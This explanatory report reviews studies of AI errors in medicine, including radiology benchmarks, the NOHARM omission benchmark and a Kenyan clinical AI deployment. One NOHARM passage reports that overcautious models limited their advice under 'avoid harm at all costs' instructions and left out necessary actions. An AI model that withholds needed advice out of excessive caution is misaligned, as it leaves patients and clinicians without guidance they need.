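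Radiologists make the same kind of error and have called it "satisfaction of search" since the 1960s. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Satisfaction of search* by hiding faint and obvious faces in photographs of forests. Eighteen radiologists found a faint face 68.5% of the time when it was alone and 50.0% of the time when the same picture also contained an obvious one. Among 60 people without medical training, those who kept looking longer after finding an obvious face found more of the faint ones. But stopping early may not fully explain the error. In the first test of the idea on real chest X-rays, described in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, radiologists spent as long on films with two abnormalities as on films with one.

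The AI error resembles the human one in its result, but the cause may be different. A model receives the whole image at once, so saying that it "stopped" after one finding describes its answer, since nobody observed it searching. Sharma and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finding something rather than for accounting for the whole film. They propose scoring a system on each image by the share of expert-identified findings it reports. On the film with two fractures, the system that found only the thigh fracture would score 50%. The human experiments also suggest that a doctor checking such an answer could miss a fainter finding, because the answer supplies the obvious one before the doctor has looked for others.

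### How far to trust the ClinEdge results

Sharma and colleagues warn that 21% is not an everyday success rate, since they chose every case for its difficulty. They say a surgical trainee should be able to handle the material, but they had no physicians answer the same questions, so nobody knows whether trainees would pass 80% of the cases or 40%.

Physicians have been tested on a separate collection of difficult scans. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), researchers gave 50 cases to five AI models, and the best, GPT-5, diagnosed 30% correctly. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that radiologists diagnosed 83% of the same cases correctly and trainees 45%, while a newer Gemini model reached 51% two months later. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that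 the laboratory has since tested 16 models on 200 cases. The best models came close to the radiologists in raw accuracy. The gap was wider on a score that deducts points for confident wrong answers, where the radiologists earned 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 758. The same model passed only 7 of the 32 ClinEdge cases. Since radiologists also lost half the points on hard scans, the ClinEdge pass rate is weak evidence of how far AI lags behind doctors.

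AI models sometimes score higher than doctors when they have more than a scan and a few lines of text to work with. In one analysis of real hospital patients in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, the AI models averaged 2.93 and the expert panel 2.57, scored against a more senior panel's diagnoses. A jury of LLMs did the scoring, so the comparison is less reliable than if physicians had done it.

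The number of reviewers makes the ClinEdge grading look stronger than it is. The nineteen physicians saw Sharma's verdict and decided whether to object, rather than grading the answers afresh, and this tends to pull reviewers towards the existing grade. The paper doesn't report how often they objected, so readers can't judge inter-rater agreement. Eleven of the nineteen work at the teaching hospital in Jaipur where Sharma trained. Sixteen are orthopaedic specialists and none is listed as a radiologist, although nearly every case depends on reading a scan. If orthopaedic surgeons from one hospital share a treatment habit, the panel would accept it as correct.

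The authors also say that they may sell evaluations on the 28 private cases to AI developers, and a test that every leading system fails is easier to sell. None of this casts much doubt on a finding such as a missed kneecap fracture, but the verdicts on treatment, such as whether an operation was too extensive, depend far more on the graders.

### Do the systems fail together, or are the cases just hard?

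Sharma and colleagues attribute the shared failures to similar training data. They calculated that any two systems received the same verdict, pass or fail, on 74.4% of cases on average, compared with 66.8% expected by chance. The chance figure matches the agreement between two systems that each pass a random 21% of cases (0.21² + 0.79²). The excess is modest, with a kappa of about 0.23. When one system failed a case, another failed it about 84% of the time, compared with 79% by chance. Most of the overlap therefore comes from the systems' low pass rates. All seven systems failed eleven cases together, compared with about six expected by chance.

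Even this excess need not come from similar training. The chance figure is calculated as if all cases were equally hard, but if some are harder for every system, independent systems will fail together on those. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an experiment from the 1980s in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicted. Software theorists had already explained that this is to be expected, because different designs still fail on the same difficult inputs.

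Identical wrong answers are better evidence of a common cause than identical verdicts, because there are usually several ways to be wrong. The ClinEdge figures need some caution here too. Several of the wrong options were answers that AI systems had given to the open questions, so such systems were already prone to choose them, and the question about the broken pelvis had only two wrong options. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a far larger comparison of 71 LLMs on 14,042 general-knowledge questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

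### Cases that AI systems and physicians both missed

In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) included physicians, unlike ClinEdge. They wrote 150 fictional primary-care cases in Polish, without scans, and had an AI model play the patient in a text conversation. Five AI systems and eight physicians asked their own questions, then gave a diagnosis and a plan. The systems were Doctorina, a commercial AI doctor, and four general models, Gemini, Claude, GPT and Kimi.

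Doctorina's main diagnosis matched the reference in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for the physicians. Six of the nine authors work for Doctorina or helped to develop it. The reviewers could see who had written each answer, and the physicians worked through 30 cases in about six hours without reference materials. All of this may have favoured Doctorina.

The shared misses are easier to believe, since a developer gains nothing by marking its own product wrong. All five systems missed the main diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed the same case only about once in a thousand cases, so even one shared miss would have been unlikely. In seven of the eight cases, every physician who saw the case also missed the diagnosis. Only one or two physicians saw each case, but at their usual error rate they would have missed about two of the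 eight.

This makes it unlikely that something peculiar to AI explains all eight misses. Some of the diseases may have presented unusually, and in other cases the systems and physicians may have failed to ask a crucial question. The reference diagnosis may also have been debatable, although three clinicians had approved each one. Nkansah and colleagues suggest studying these cases for such reasons. Until somebody does, the seven misses could be errors that physicians cannot recognise or cases in which the reference diagnosis is wrong.

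### A second AI as a second opinion

Someone who doubts one chatbot's answer can easily ask another. The Doctorina comparison allows a rough estimate of how much this helps, because it reports how often the two most accurate systems, Doctorina and Kimi, were both right about a case.

| | Kimi right | Kimi wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina right | 106 | 17 |
| Doctorina wrong | 12 | 15 |

Kimi had the right diagnosis in 12 of the 27 cases that Doctorina missed, so a second system can help. But Kimi was wrong in 17 cases that Doctorina got right, so a patient who always switched to Kimi's answer would have done slightly worse than one who ignored it. Both systems were wrong in the other 15 cases that Doctorina missed, compared with about six expected if their errors were independent. In those cases, the patient may have received the same wrong diagnosis twice or two different ones, which would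 at least have been a warning.

Choosing a system from another company helps less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two systems are both wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two systems each misread 30% of a hospital's scans. If their errors were independent, both would misread 9% of the scans. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, that share is 16.6%, and with 0.26 it is 14.5%. Halving each system's error rate to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the share to 6.8%, so accuracy matters more than variety in this example. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families,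 but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. They tested short true-or-false claims and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, so the exact figures may not hold for scans.

Physicians are more promising second readers than other AI systems because their errors differ more from an AI's. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that mixed groups of physicians and LLMs diagnosed over 2,000 written cases more accurately than groups of only physicians or only LLMs. The advantage depends on each side answering independently. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which an AI model included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. They therefore want clinicians to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's,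 and hospitals to send disagreements to another physician who has seen neither answer.

They also want hospitals to measure how often an AI system and their clinicians are wrong about the same cases before they buy it. In their invented example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases, and its clinicians are wrong in 95 and the AI in 75. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, but both are wrong in 15. The AI is still right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians got wrong, and it adds 60 errors of its own in cases they got right. In the 15 cases that both got wrong, comparing their answers may not reveal the error, and the hospital knows about these cases only because the audit checked every case against a reference standard.

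## Advice that leaves out a needed test or treatment

Gaps in an AI system's written advice are harder to check than its reading of an X-ray, because a doctor who doubts the reading can look at the film again. To find a gap in advice, the doctor has to work out what it should have contained, and physicians often disagree about that. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called NOHARM to measure such gaps. They collected real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists, asked physicians to rate thousands of possible responses, and counted how often AI systems left out something important or recommended something harmful. They published the benchmark in December 2025 and released a thorough revision in July 2026.

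### From consultation to test case

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies without seeing the patient. The team started with 16,399 consultations and kept the 4,356 that were recent and had a reply. Three physicians picked 149 candidates from ten frequently consulted specialties and altered details that might identify the patients. Specialists reviewed each case and its recommendations, and any of them could veto it. The final set has 100 cases, ten per specialty. The reviewers adjusted the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of the cases, so the test cases are somewhat tidier than the original messages.

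To list everything a doctor might sensibly or wrongly do in each case, the team also prompted eight LLMs for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations. The LLMs produced 17,278 options, and merging duplicates left 4,249, about 42 per case. Three physicians, either two specialists and an internist or three specialists, rated each option on a scale from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings. For options that counted as appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within two points of one another 95.5% of the time. This agreement is high, but the figure excludes options in the uncertain middle of the scale, where physicians are most likely to differ.

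Because LLMs wrote the list, it may lack a necessary action that none of the eight models proposed, and then no system loses points for leaving that action out. AI systems often fail on the same cases, so NOHARM may undercount the omissions they share.

The revision added 1,000 variants of the 100 cases. Physicians changed details in ways that should not affect the right response, to test whether the systems' advice stayed the same. Every model did worse on the variants.

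### How an omission gets its score

Wu and colleagues explain the scoring with a simple bladder infection. The patient needs a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. An answer loses points for prescribing an opioid for the pain or sending the patient to the emergency department. It also loses points for leaving out the antibiotic, and it loses more the more harm the physicians thought this could cause. If two antibiotics are equally good, recommending either one is enough.

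A case counts towards the severe total if the answer contains at least one severe error of either kind. The unanimity rule for severe errors keeps this count conservative.

The team also calculates an overall score, called a severity-weighted F1. It combines precision, the share of the system's recommendations that were right, with recall, the share of the needed actions that the system recommended. Mild errors have a weight of 1, moderate ones 8 and severe ones 24. In an invented case, a patient needs seven actions. Leaving out one of them would be a severe error, leaving out either of two others would be moderate, and the remaining four are minor. The total weight is 24 + 8 + 8 + 4 = 44. An answer that includes everything except the most important action covers six of the seven, or 86%. Weighted by severity, its recall is only 20/44, or 45%. If the answer recommends nothing wrong, its precision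 is 100%, and the F1 is

2 × 1.00 × 0.45 / (1.00 + 0.45) ≈ 0.62

Physicians rated each option, but they did not read the systems' answers. According to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the public repository of the Stanford–Harvard network behind NOHARM, several LLM judges compare each answer with the physicians' ratings. If a judge misses a loosely worded recommendation, it records an omission that did not occur, which could make omissions look somewhat more common than they are.

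### What the AI systems left out

The main analysis covers 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools that look up medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who always recommends doing nothing, and found that this could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Klaus and MacCarthy's *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (2026) names the best and worst general models, and AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies the company's own product as the best of all.

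| Adviser | Cases with potential for severe harm | Reduction compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 37% | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick (worst LLM) | 24.6% | about 34% |
| GPT-5.5 (best general LLM) | 8.9% | about 76% |
| AMBOSS LiSA (clinical tool) | 2.9% | about 92% |

The worst model therefore removed only a third of the severe risk that would have come from ignoring the patient's problem.

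The four clinical tools, AMBOSS LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health, did better as a group than the four best general models. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four tools, so hospitals have little reason to choose between them on this basis. AMBOSS nevertheless advertises its first place, and Doximity's head of medical AI also announced a win, in Mullie (2026), *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*. The clinical tools' lead over general models may depend on the test. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 Nature Medicine article whose title reports the opposite result on other medical benchmarks. Scores were also lower when testers typed the cases into the products by hand, as a doctor would, than when they used the automated connection, though the two tests took place at different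 times.

The first version of NOHARM, from December 2025, reported potential for severe harm in up to about 22% of cases, and omissions made up about 77% of errors. The revision's figures are slightly higher, but the team changed the models, the prompts and the set of cases, so the increase does not mean that AI advice got worse. The low end of the range changed more, because the revision includes more clinical tools and newer models. The comparison with physicians also grew, from ten internists answering 30 of the cases to a randomised study of 101 doctors.

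In the first version, models that gave only a few, clearly justified recommendations were often less safe because they left out necessary actions, which helps to explain why omissions dominate. GPT-5 gave safer advice when told to maximise benefit and minimise harm than when told to limit its recommendations to five where possible and "avoid harm at all costs". Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a great deal, was safer with the second instruction. The safest models made a moderate number of recommendations. A developer who trains a medical chatbot to avoid saying anything risky may therefore reduce visible errors but increase the number of omissions, which readers can't see.

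### How far the NOHARM figures apply

The NOHARM figures cannot show how often popular chatbots give potentially dangerous health advice, although Klaus and MacCarthy present them that way. NOHARM's cases were puzzling enough that a doctor asked a specialist for help, and the physicians selected those with enough detail and clinical importance. The cases are written in medical language and often contain test results, whereas a patient might type two sentences. Everyday questions are easier on average, but patients' descriptions are less complete, so the true rate for patients could be higher or lower.

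The cases mostly come from outpatients who were not acutely ill, so they provide little evidence about emergency or hospital care. The ratings reflect the habits of academic medical centres. The scoring covers only potential harm and treats most actions as independent of one another. In practice, a doctor who receives an incomplete plan may notice the gap at the next visit, or a missing test may lead to several further mistakes.

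Stanford, private foundations and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the work. The team paid for its use of the AI systems and received no financial support from organisations whose models it tested. Adam Rodman, a senior author, consults for Google DeepMind as a visiting researcher, and Google's models are in the ranking. Neither the best general model nor the best clinical tool is Google's, so there is no sign that his role affected the result.

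### Why an omission is hard to notice

In one of the public NOHARM cases, a cancer patient had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that stimulates the immune system against tumours and is usually given every few weeks. ARISE's sample answer is to refer the patient urgently to an allergist and hold the next dose until the allergist has cleared it.

If an AI system gave the same answer without the second instruction, it would still name the reaction, grade its severity correctly and send the patient to the right specialist, and every sentence would be true. But if the next infusion is scheduled before the allergist's first available appointment, the patient could receive the drug again and have a worse reaction.

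A false statement is easier to catch than an omission because the reader has something specific to doubt. If the answer recommended doubling the next dose, the doctor could look up the drug, and a pharmacist or nurse would probably object. To notice that the instruction to hold the dose is missing, the doctor has to think of holding it without any prompting and then check whether the answer mentions it. References do not help much, because a citation supports a statement in the text and does not show what else the cited guideline recommends.

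The doctors who most need the advice are the least likely to notice what is missing. A primary-care doctor writes to an allergist because the problem lies outside their own experience. An allergist has less reason to ask for advice, but would probably notice that the instruction to hold the dose was missing.

NOHARM's physicians avoided this difficulty because they worked from a list. Deciding whether holding the dose was necessary is much easier than thinking of it. A hospital could do something similar for common problems by giving reviewers a checklist of essential actions before they read the AI's answer. For unusual problems, the hospital would first need a new list, and NOHARM needed eight LLMs and 29 physicians to cover 100 cases.

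### 101 physicians with and without AI

Wu and colleagues also tested how well physicians handle these cases. They recruited 101 fully qualified generalist physicians from academic and community practices across the United States. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two with conventional resources but no AI, two with the option of consulting GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resources they liked, including AI. The order varied so that practice or fatigue would not favour one condition.

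Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gain was modest, partly because some physicians with access to the AI did not use it. Those who did use it outscored the others by a wider margin, but this comparison is weaker evidence because physicians chose whether to use the AI, and those who chose to may have differed in other ways.

Even with AI, the physicians scored below many AI systems working alone. The chat records help explain why. In the 222 cases in which a physician consulted GPT-5.4, it often recommended an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. Physicians sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more did not improve the score. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's answers alone, because each included appropriate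 actions that the other had left out.

The doctors in this study dropped good advice, whereas the usual worry about automation bias is that a doctor will accept a machine's wrong advice. The study does not establish why they dropped it. Some may have disagreed with a recommendation, skimmed a long answer, or considered an item too obvious to write down. A doctor who leaves "tell the patient when to come back" out of a written plan might still say it in the consulting room, but the scoring would count it as an omission. The physicians received an instruction encouraging completeness, as the models did in one test condition, which should have reduced this problem.

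The method may also favour AI. LLMs both proposed the options and judged the answers, so a useful action that only a human would suggest could receive no credit. The cases were ones that generalists had found difficult enough to refer, which puts generalists at a disadvantage.

Even allowing for this, the trial weakens the view that a physician is automatically the safer judge. A generalist working without AI cannot be relied on to produce a complete plan for checking an AI's answer, at least on problems that call for a specialist. In the smaller comparison of December 2025, ten internists without AI also did worse on safety than the best LLM. However, physicians set the standard in both studies, and no AI system met it in every case. These physicians had the relevant specialty, worked in groups of three and had the options in front of them. Physicians in the trial were also not asked to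 find errors in an AI's answer, so the trial does not show how often they would notice a harmful recommendation.

A second AI system can add some of what the first leaves out. Wu and colleagues had one model review another's advice, which raised the scores of general models. Scores were 2.6 percentage points higher when a model reviewed a different model's answer than when it reviewed its own. Which model did the final review affected the score more than whether the two models differed.

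### Incomplete lists of possible diagnoses

The omissions in NOHARM are mostly missing actions, but a model can also make an earlier omission by leaving a disease out of the differential diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 LLMs at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, using 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the models answered questions about the possible diagnoses, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Many questions had more than one correct option, and an answer was fully correct only if it included all of them and no wrong ones.

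HealthDay (2026) reports that all 21 models failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis, compared with less than 40% for the final diagnosis. Peter Attia MD, a physician's health website, puts their average accuracy on differential diagnosis at around 75%. Both figures can be true because only the accuracy figure gives partial credit.

Suppose a question lists six diseases, and the model has to decide for each whether it belongs in the differential. If it decides correctly 75% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all six right is

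0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18

So the model fails 82% of the questions even though it makes the right decision for three-quarters of the diseases. At 92% accuracy per disease, which is 17 points higher, the chance of a perfect answer rises to 61% and the failure rate falls by 43 points to 39%.

| Type of question | Accuracy with partial credit | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | around 75% | less than 20% |
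| Final diagnosis | around 85–95% | more than 60% |

Mass General Brigham's announcement, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, appears to mix the two scales. It reports that the models reach a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but fail at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The first figure fits the lenient scale and the second fits the strict one, so the gap looks larger than it is on either scale. Even with partial credit, though, Rao and colleagues' statistical model still puts accuracy on differential diagnosis about 21 points below accuracy on final diagnosis.

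The strict rule also treats all mistakes alike. A model fails whether it leaves out a ruptured aneurysm or lists every dangerous disease but adds one unlikely, harmless condition. The 80% figure therefore does not measure how often models make dangerous omissions. NOHARM's severity grades are more useful for that, although they required far more work by physicians.

Rao and colleagues also combined accuracy on five types of question into a single score, called PrIME-LLM. They plot the five accuracies on a five-cornered chart and measure the area, so that a model with one weak spot loses points. The scores ranged from 64% to 78%, while overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. Most of that drop occurs because the area depends on the square of accuracy. A model with 85% accuracy on every type of question scores only 72% (0.85 × 0.85), even though it has no weak spot. The new score ranks the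 models almost exactly as plain accuracy does.

The study has other limits. Nine medical students graded the answers, with only one grader per response, so nobody knows how often two graders would have agreed. The team switched off web search and the models' optional reasoning settings, so the results are a baseline, and several of the models are now well out of date. The cases are public, so the models may have encountered them during training. No clinicians answered the questions, and they might well have had a high failure rate under the strict rule too. An NIH training grant partly supported Rao. The only declared interest is one author's unrelated advisory work on medical device cybersecurity, but the group promotes PrIME-LLM to developers and hospitals as a standard measure.

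The high scores for final diagnosis also depend on the test results that the cases supply. As Mass General Brigham points out, a model that left the right disease out of its differential still received the results of the right tests at the next step. In a clinic, a doctor who relied on the incomplete differential might never order the test that would reveal the disease.

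## An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics and what a physician panel found

Written test cases cannot show what happens when a clinician receives AI advice during a patient's visit. Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced an LLM adviser called AI Consult in February 2024. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who are not physicians but may diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of study and a supervised internship. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

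In the first version of AI Consult, the officer clicked a button in the electronic patient record and chose one of four kinds of advice. The software sent OpenAI's GPT-4o the notes, test results, diagnosis and prescriptions entered so far, without the patient's name. The reply appeared in a text box, and the officer could follow or ignore it. Nobody had trained the model on Kenyan patients or given it the Kenyan treatment guidelines.

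A panel of Kenyan physicians read 1,469 of the tool's replies from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. Officers, however, rated 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Penda's quality team had also audited 100 early replies and judged none of them unsafe (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

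### How the panel worked

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe the panel's review in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Penda advertised for reviewers on social media in January 2025, and 162 people applied. Applicants needed a Kenyan medical licence, a completed internship and at least one hour of practice a week. After interviews, Penda made offers to 30 of the 46 who qualified. Agweyu and colleagues call the panel experienced, but doctors who had just finished their internship would also have met the requirements.

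The reviewers attended a half-day workshop and then scored the same 30 records as a test, which they all passed. Four of the study's authors, two of whom work for Penda, had already scored these records independently and agreed on the right answers. Reviewers passed if at least half of their answers matched the agreed ones and none differed by two points or more. On questions about harm, they could confuse low with moderate, or severe with life-threatening, but not low with severe.

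The team drew a random sample of 1,500 consultations, balanced by age, and excluded 30 test records and one routine follow-up visit, leaving 1,469. All used the "comprehensive" setting, which returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, gaps in the examination and treatment. Most officers preferred a one-paragraph summary, and Obong’o and colleagues report that the comprehensive setting's share of monthly use fell from 13% in July to 9% in September. Officers also tended to consult the AI on difficult cases. The panel therefore reviewed the longest replies, probably to harder questions than average, and short replies could have a different error rate.

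For each consultation, a reviewer read the officer's original notes, the AI's first reply and the final record, with Kenya's national guidelines at hand. One physician read most of the records alone. A second physician read a random tenth of them without knowing the first one's scores. None of the reviewers examined a patient, but some physicians in the Nigerian clinics described in the next section did.

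### Advice that followed the guidelines and could still do harm

| Panel's verdict on the AI's reply | Replies (of 1,469) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully or mostly in line with local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
| Contained hallucinated content | 50 | 3.4% |
| Contained a potentially harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harm rated as a major concern | 37 | 2.5% |
| Harmful advice wholly or partly in the final record | 67 | 4.6% |

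Only 14 replies departed from the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful replies were rated fully or mostly in line with them. A reply can be both harmful and mostly in line with guidelines if, for example, it recommends the standard treatment, fluids and follow-up but adds one unsuitable drug. A clinic that checked its AI system only for agreement with guidelines would therefore have approved most of the replies that the panel considered harmful.

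The most common problem was an unsuitable drug, in 54 replies. The AI left out a critical possible diagnosis in 37 replies and gave a wrong diagnosis in 17. The panel also found six wrong or unsafe doses, three unsuitable tests, three recommendations that did not fit the local setting and 24 other concerns. Some replies had more than one problem.

The officers' own notes were often worse, so ignoring AI Consult also carried risk. The panel found a safety concern in 547 of the 1,469 records (37%) as they stood before any AI advice, and in 137 of these the potential harm was severe or life-threatening. The main problems were again unsuitable drugs and missing diagnoses.

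### A missing pregnancy test and a normal oxygen reading

One of the AI's replies, about a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, did not mention a pregnancy test. Agweyu and colleagues list this reply among 24 with major gaps in diagnostic reasoning or misleading information.

Pain there suggests appendicitis, but it can also come from an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb, usually in a fallopian tube. If the tube ruptures, the woman can bleed to death. Some women with an ectopic pregnancy do not know they are pregnant, so doctors routinely give women of childbearing age with this kind of pain a urine pregnancy test, which is cheap and takes minutes. A reply that discussed appendicitis, a urinary infection and an ultrasound scan would look thorough even if it omitted this test.

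In the second example, the AI wrongly flagged a patient's blood oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal. Nairobi lies about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the thinner air gives healthy people somewhat lower readings than at the coast. The panel counted this as a hallucination, although the AI had misinterpreted a real number rather than invented one. Kenyan physicians recognised the mistake, but a doctor who had only worked at sea level might have agreed with the AI. An officer who trusted the warning might order a needless chest X-ray or send the patient to hospital, while one who recognised the error might take the next oxygen warning less seriously.

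The paper does not say whether either reply was among the 115 harmful ones. Local knowledge also helped reviewers catch other hallucinations, such as the AI expanding "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". Of the 50 hallucinations, 14 involved misread abbreviations or drug names, eight contradicted the officer's notes and eight misinterpreted measurements. The reviewers did not explain clearly enough what was wrong in the other 20, so those verdicts are hard to check.

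### Did officers follow harmful advice more readily?

AI Consult also reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 consultations, fully in 67 and partly in 51. The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, but its own breakdown contradicts this. For example, when a child came in with a cough and abdominal pain, the AI flagged that the notes also mentioned long-standing soiling, which can be a sign of constipation. The officer then examined the child, added the diagnosis and prescribed laxatives and a toilet routine. For a 25-year-old woman with a runny nose, the AI flagged signs of anaemia in a blood count that the officer had not commented on.

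Officers kept a risky plan in 420 consultations, although the AI had given helpful guidance in 362 of them. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice (67 of 115), and conclude that they were much more likely to follow harmful advice. Counting only consultations with helpful guidance raises the 22% to 25% (118 of 480).

The gap may partly result from how the panel counted. The team re-examined the 37 major concerns and found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. If the officer then changed nothing, the mistake remained in the final record and a reviewer could count the harmful advice as adopted, whereas helpful advice counted as adopted only if the officer changed something. Officers made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all consultations,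 so inaction alone would make harmful advice look more persuasive.

This effect alone could produce the study's figure of 58%, even if officers treated good and bad advice alike. Suppose they act on 25% of all advice, and 44 of every 100 harmful replies endorse an existing mistake. All 44 would appear to be adopted, as would a quarter of the other 56, or 14, for a total of 58. The paper does not report how many of the 115 replies were endorsements of this kind, so unequal uptake remains possible but unproven.

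There is stronger evidence that officers ignored a lot of good advice. Interviews suggest they did so partly because they lost confidence in AI Consult when it recommended tests or drugs that their clinic did not have. Agweyu and colleagues also suspect overconfidence. At least some officers rejected bad advice. In one published example, the officer overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. In another, the officer followed harmful advice and prescribed an unsuitable antibiotic.

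### How much the count depends on the reviewers

One of the 30 reviewers reported 10 of the 37 major concerns. Reviewers read between two and four batches of 30 records, so at the panel's average rate this person would have reported between 1.5 and 3. Without this reviewer's records, the share of replies with a major concern falls from 2.5% to about 2%. The reviewer may have been too strict, or may have noticed dangers that the others overlooked. Telling which is right would require a second reading of the same records, and most records had just one reader.

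The later audit of the major concerns partly supports the first explanation. Agweyu and colleagues report that many of these concerns were judgement calls rather than clear errors. But the audit covered only replies that a reviewer had already flagged, so it could lower the count but could not add harmful advice that a lone reviewer had missed.

The paper's figures for inter-rater agreement are in a supplement, and its main text reports only that "some variability persisted". About 147 records, a tenth of the total, were double-read. At the overall rate, a reader would have flagged only 11 or 12 of them as harmful, which makes agreement hard to measure precisely. A different and larger panel rated Penda consultations from early 2025 for Korom and colleagues. Two physicians independently rated each of 1,387 visits, and their agreement (kappa) on whether a visit contained an error ranged from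 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests. These physicians had received detailed training, sample answers for every score and regular "office hours" for questions.

Such disagreement makes it hard for a clinic to decide when to correct its AI system. If the clinic changes the system's instructions after every flag, it may remove sound advice because one reviewer disliked it, but waiting until several reviewers agree may leave a real danger in place. A reasonable compromise would be to have a second physician read all 115 flagged replies to identify false alarms, which is far less work than reading all 1,469 replies twice. The clinic would also need a second reading of a sample of the replies that the first readers passed, to estimate how many harmful ones they missed.

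Reviewers' standards probably also explain much of the difference between the panel's findings and those of Penda's earlier audit. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, an audit of 99 usable records would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none. If only the major concerns counted as harmful, the chance would be about 8%. Penda's quality team may have used "actively harmful" only for serious dangers, though the audit also covered an earlier period and may have included other kinds of reply.

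Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the 67 patients whose cases involved harmful advice and found no resulting harm. This is reassuring about common or obvious injuries, but even with perfect follow-up, a true injury rate of up to about 4% could plausibly produce no injuries in a group this small. Patients who went to another hospital might also not appear in Penda's records, and the company was investigating its own care.

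### The redesigned AI Consult in 40,000 visits

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the record, GPT-4o checks it and returns a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. Officers can ignore a yellow bell but must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing. The model's instructions now include Penda's protocols and a summary of Kenyan guidelines.

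Korom and colleagues compared officers with and without this version in about 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Half of the officers in each clinic, chosen at random, received it. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had used AI. In the main study period, visits with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

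The study also states that AI Consult would prevent one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits, or 5.5 per 100. If that is a 16% reduction, the officers without AI made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits. The same calculation gives about 57% for treatment errors. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* warns that these unusually high starting rates, and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the benefit. The high starting rates most affect the study's projection that AI Consult would prevent 22,000 diagnostic errors a year at Penda.

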